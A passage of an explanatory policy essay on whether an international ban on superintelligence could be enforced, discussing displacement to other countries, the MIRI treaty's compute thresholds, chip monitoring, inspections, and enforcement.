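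### Where development would go

Reformers answer that a ban nobody can enforce would move development elsewhere, just as the Louisiana Lottery moved its drawings to Honduras. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make others stop, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

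Displacement also matters more for superintelligence than for gambling. Norway's ban worked even though some players moved to other games, because most of the losses disappeared. With superintelligence, a single developer abroad could cause the disaster. If superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify a ban, a ban that some developers evade would therefore do little except gain time.

*Muddling Along* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because innovation needs capital, educated workers and the rule of law, and countries that flout international norms seldom attract it. This is a good reason to think that superintelligence development would not simply move to a small rogue state. It offers little reassurance about China, which already has leading AI companies.

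An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to look fair to both. In 1946, Hatz writes, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Amodei's plan to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips has the same problem as the Baruch Plan. The MIRI treaty partly avoids this problem by giving both countries seats on its governing council, though MIRI admits that America would give up its technological lead.

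If leaders believed Miotti's argument that nobody gains from building superintelligence, that would solve the problem. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is currently worried enough. For countries that remain unconvinced, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for strict monitoring and enforcement.

Displacement is a problem for some reformers too. Barnett points out that a government needs much the same machinery to slow AI down as to halt it, and that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. The compulsory wait between models that Amodei proposed would therefore also need verification abroad. Safety plans and incident reports largely avoid this problem because they take companies so little time.

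### What enforcement would need

A ban on AI training would be easier to police than Prohibition in one way. Anyone could make alcohol at home, but a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best ones. Officials could watch those factories and the largest data centres, much as they once watched the post for lottery tickets. Enforcement has to work before training finishes, because a finished model, like alcohol, is easy to smuggle. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a small cluster of chips can run them.

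The MIRI treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and inspectors would check how data centres use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at half their peak speed would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit.

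Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such a system to taxation. Laws define what people owe, employers withhold some of it in advance, and auditors look for cheats afterwards. The equivalents for AI would be a limit on training, chips that block training beyond the limit or need a licence to run, and inspections of chip sales and computer logs. Some of the hardware does not yet exist in usable form. Barnett says the methods for monitoring chips must advance from prototypes to versions that can withstand attacks by a hostile state.

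Better software would also weaken the limits. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. At the faster rate, this would take just over a year. Companies might also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors check.

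For this reason the treaty restricts research as well as chips, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough that officials could interview them and whistleblowers could expose secret projects. The plan assumes that humans do the research, which is becoming less true because AI models already help to build their successors.

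Countries would also have to let rivals inspect sensitive sites, including military data centres. The START treaties are a hopeful precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear arsenals despite deep distrust. But an AI model is easier to copy than a missile, and Barnett thinks a country that had already trained a dangerous model might find it impossible to prove that it had deleted every copy.

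Such powers could serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts some nuclear research. The first argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but the second will do little to reassure anyone who objects to the existing surveillance.

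If a country openly defied the treaty, the response would be diplomacy, then sanctions, and finally disruption of the offending project, which Barnett says might mean military force in extreme cases. A country that broke the treaty might advance quickly, because the treaty leaves chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade of warning, but at a much higher cost.

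Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI later, not to halt it now. He proposes that they track chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it, keep advanced chip-making in few countries, and talk to China. These steps would be a much smaller burden than a ban, and several would also help reformers enforce ordinary rules. He thinks governments should take them early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model should not exist.

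Even a working agreement might not last as long as needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.
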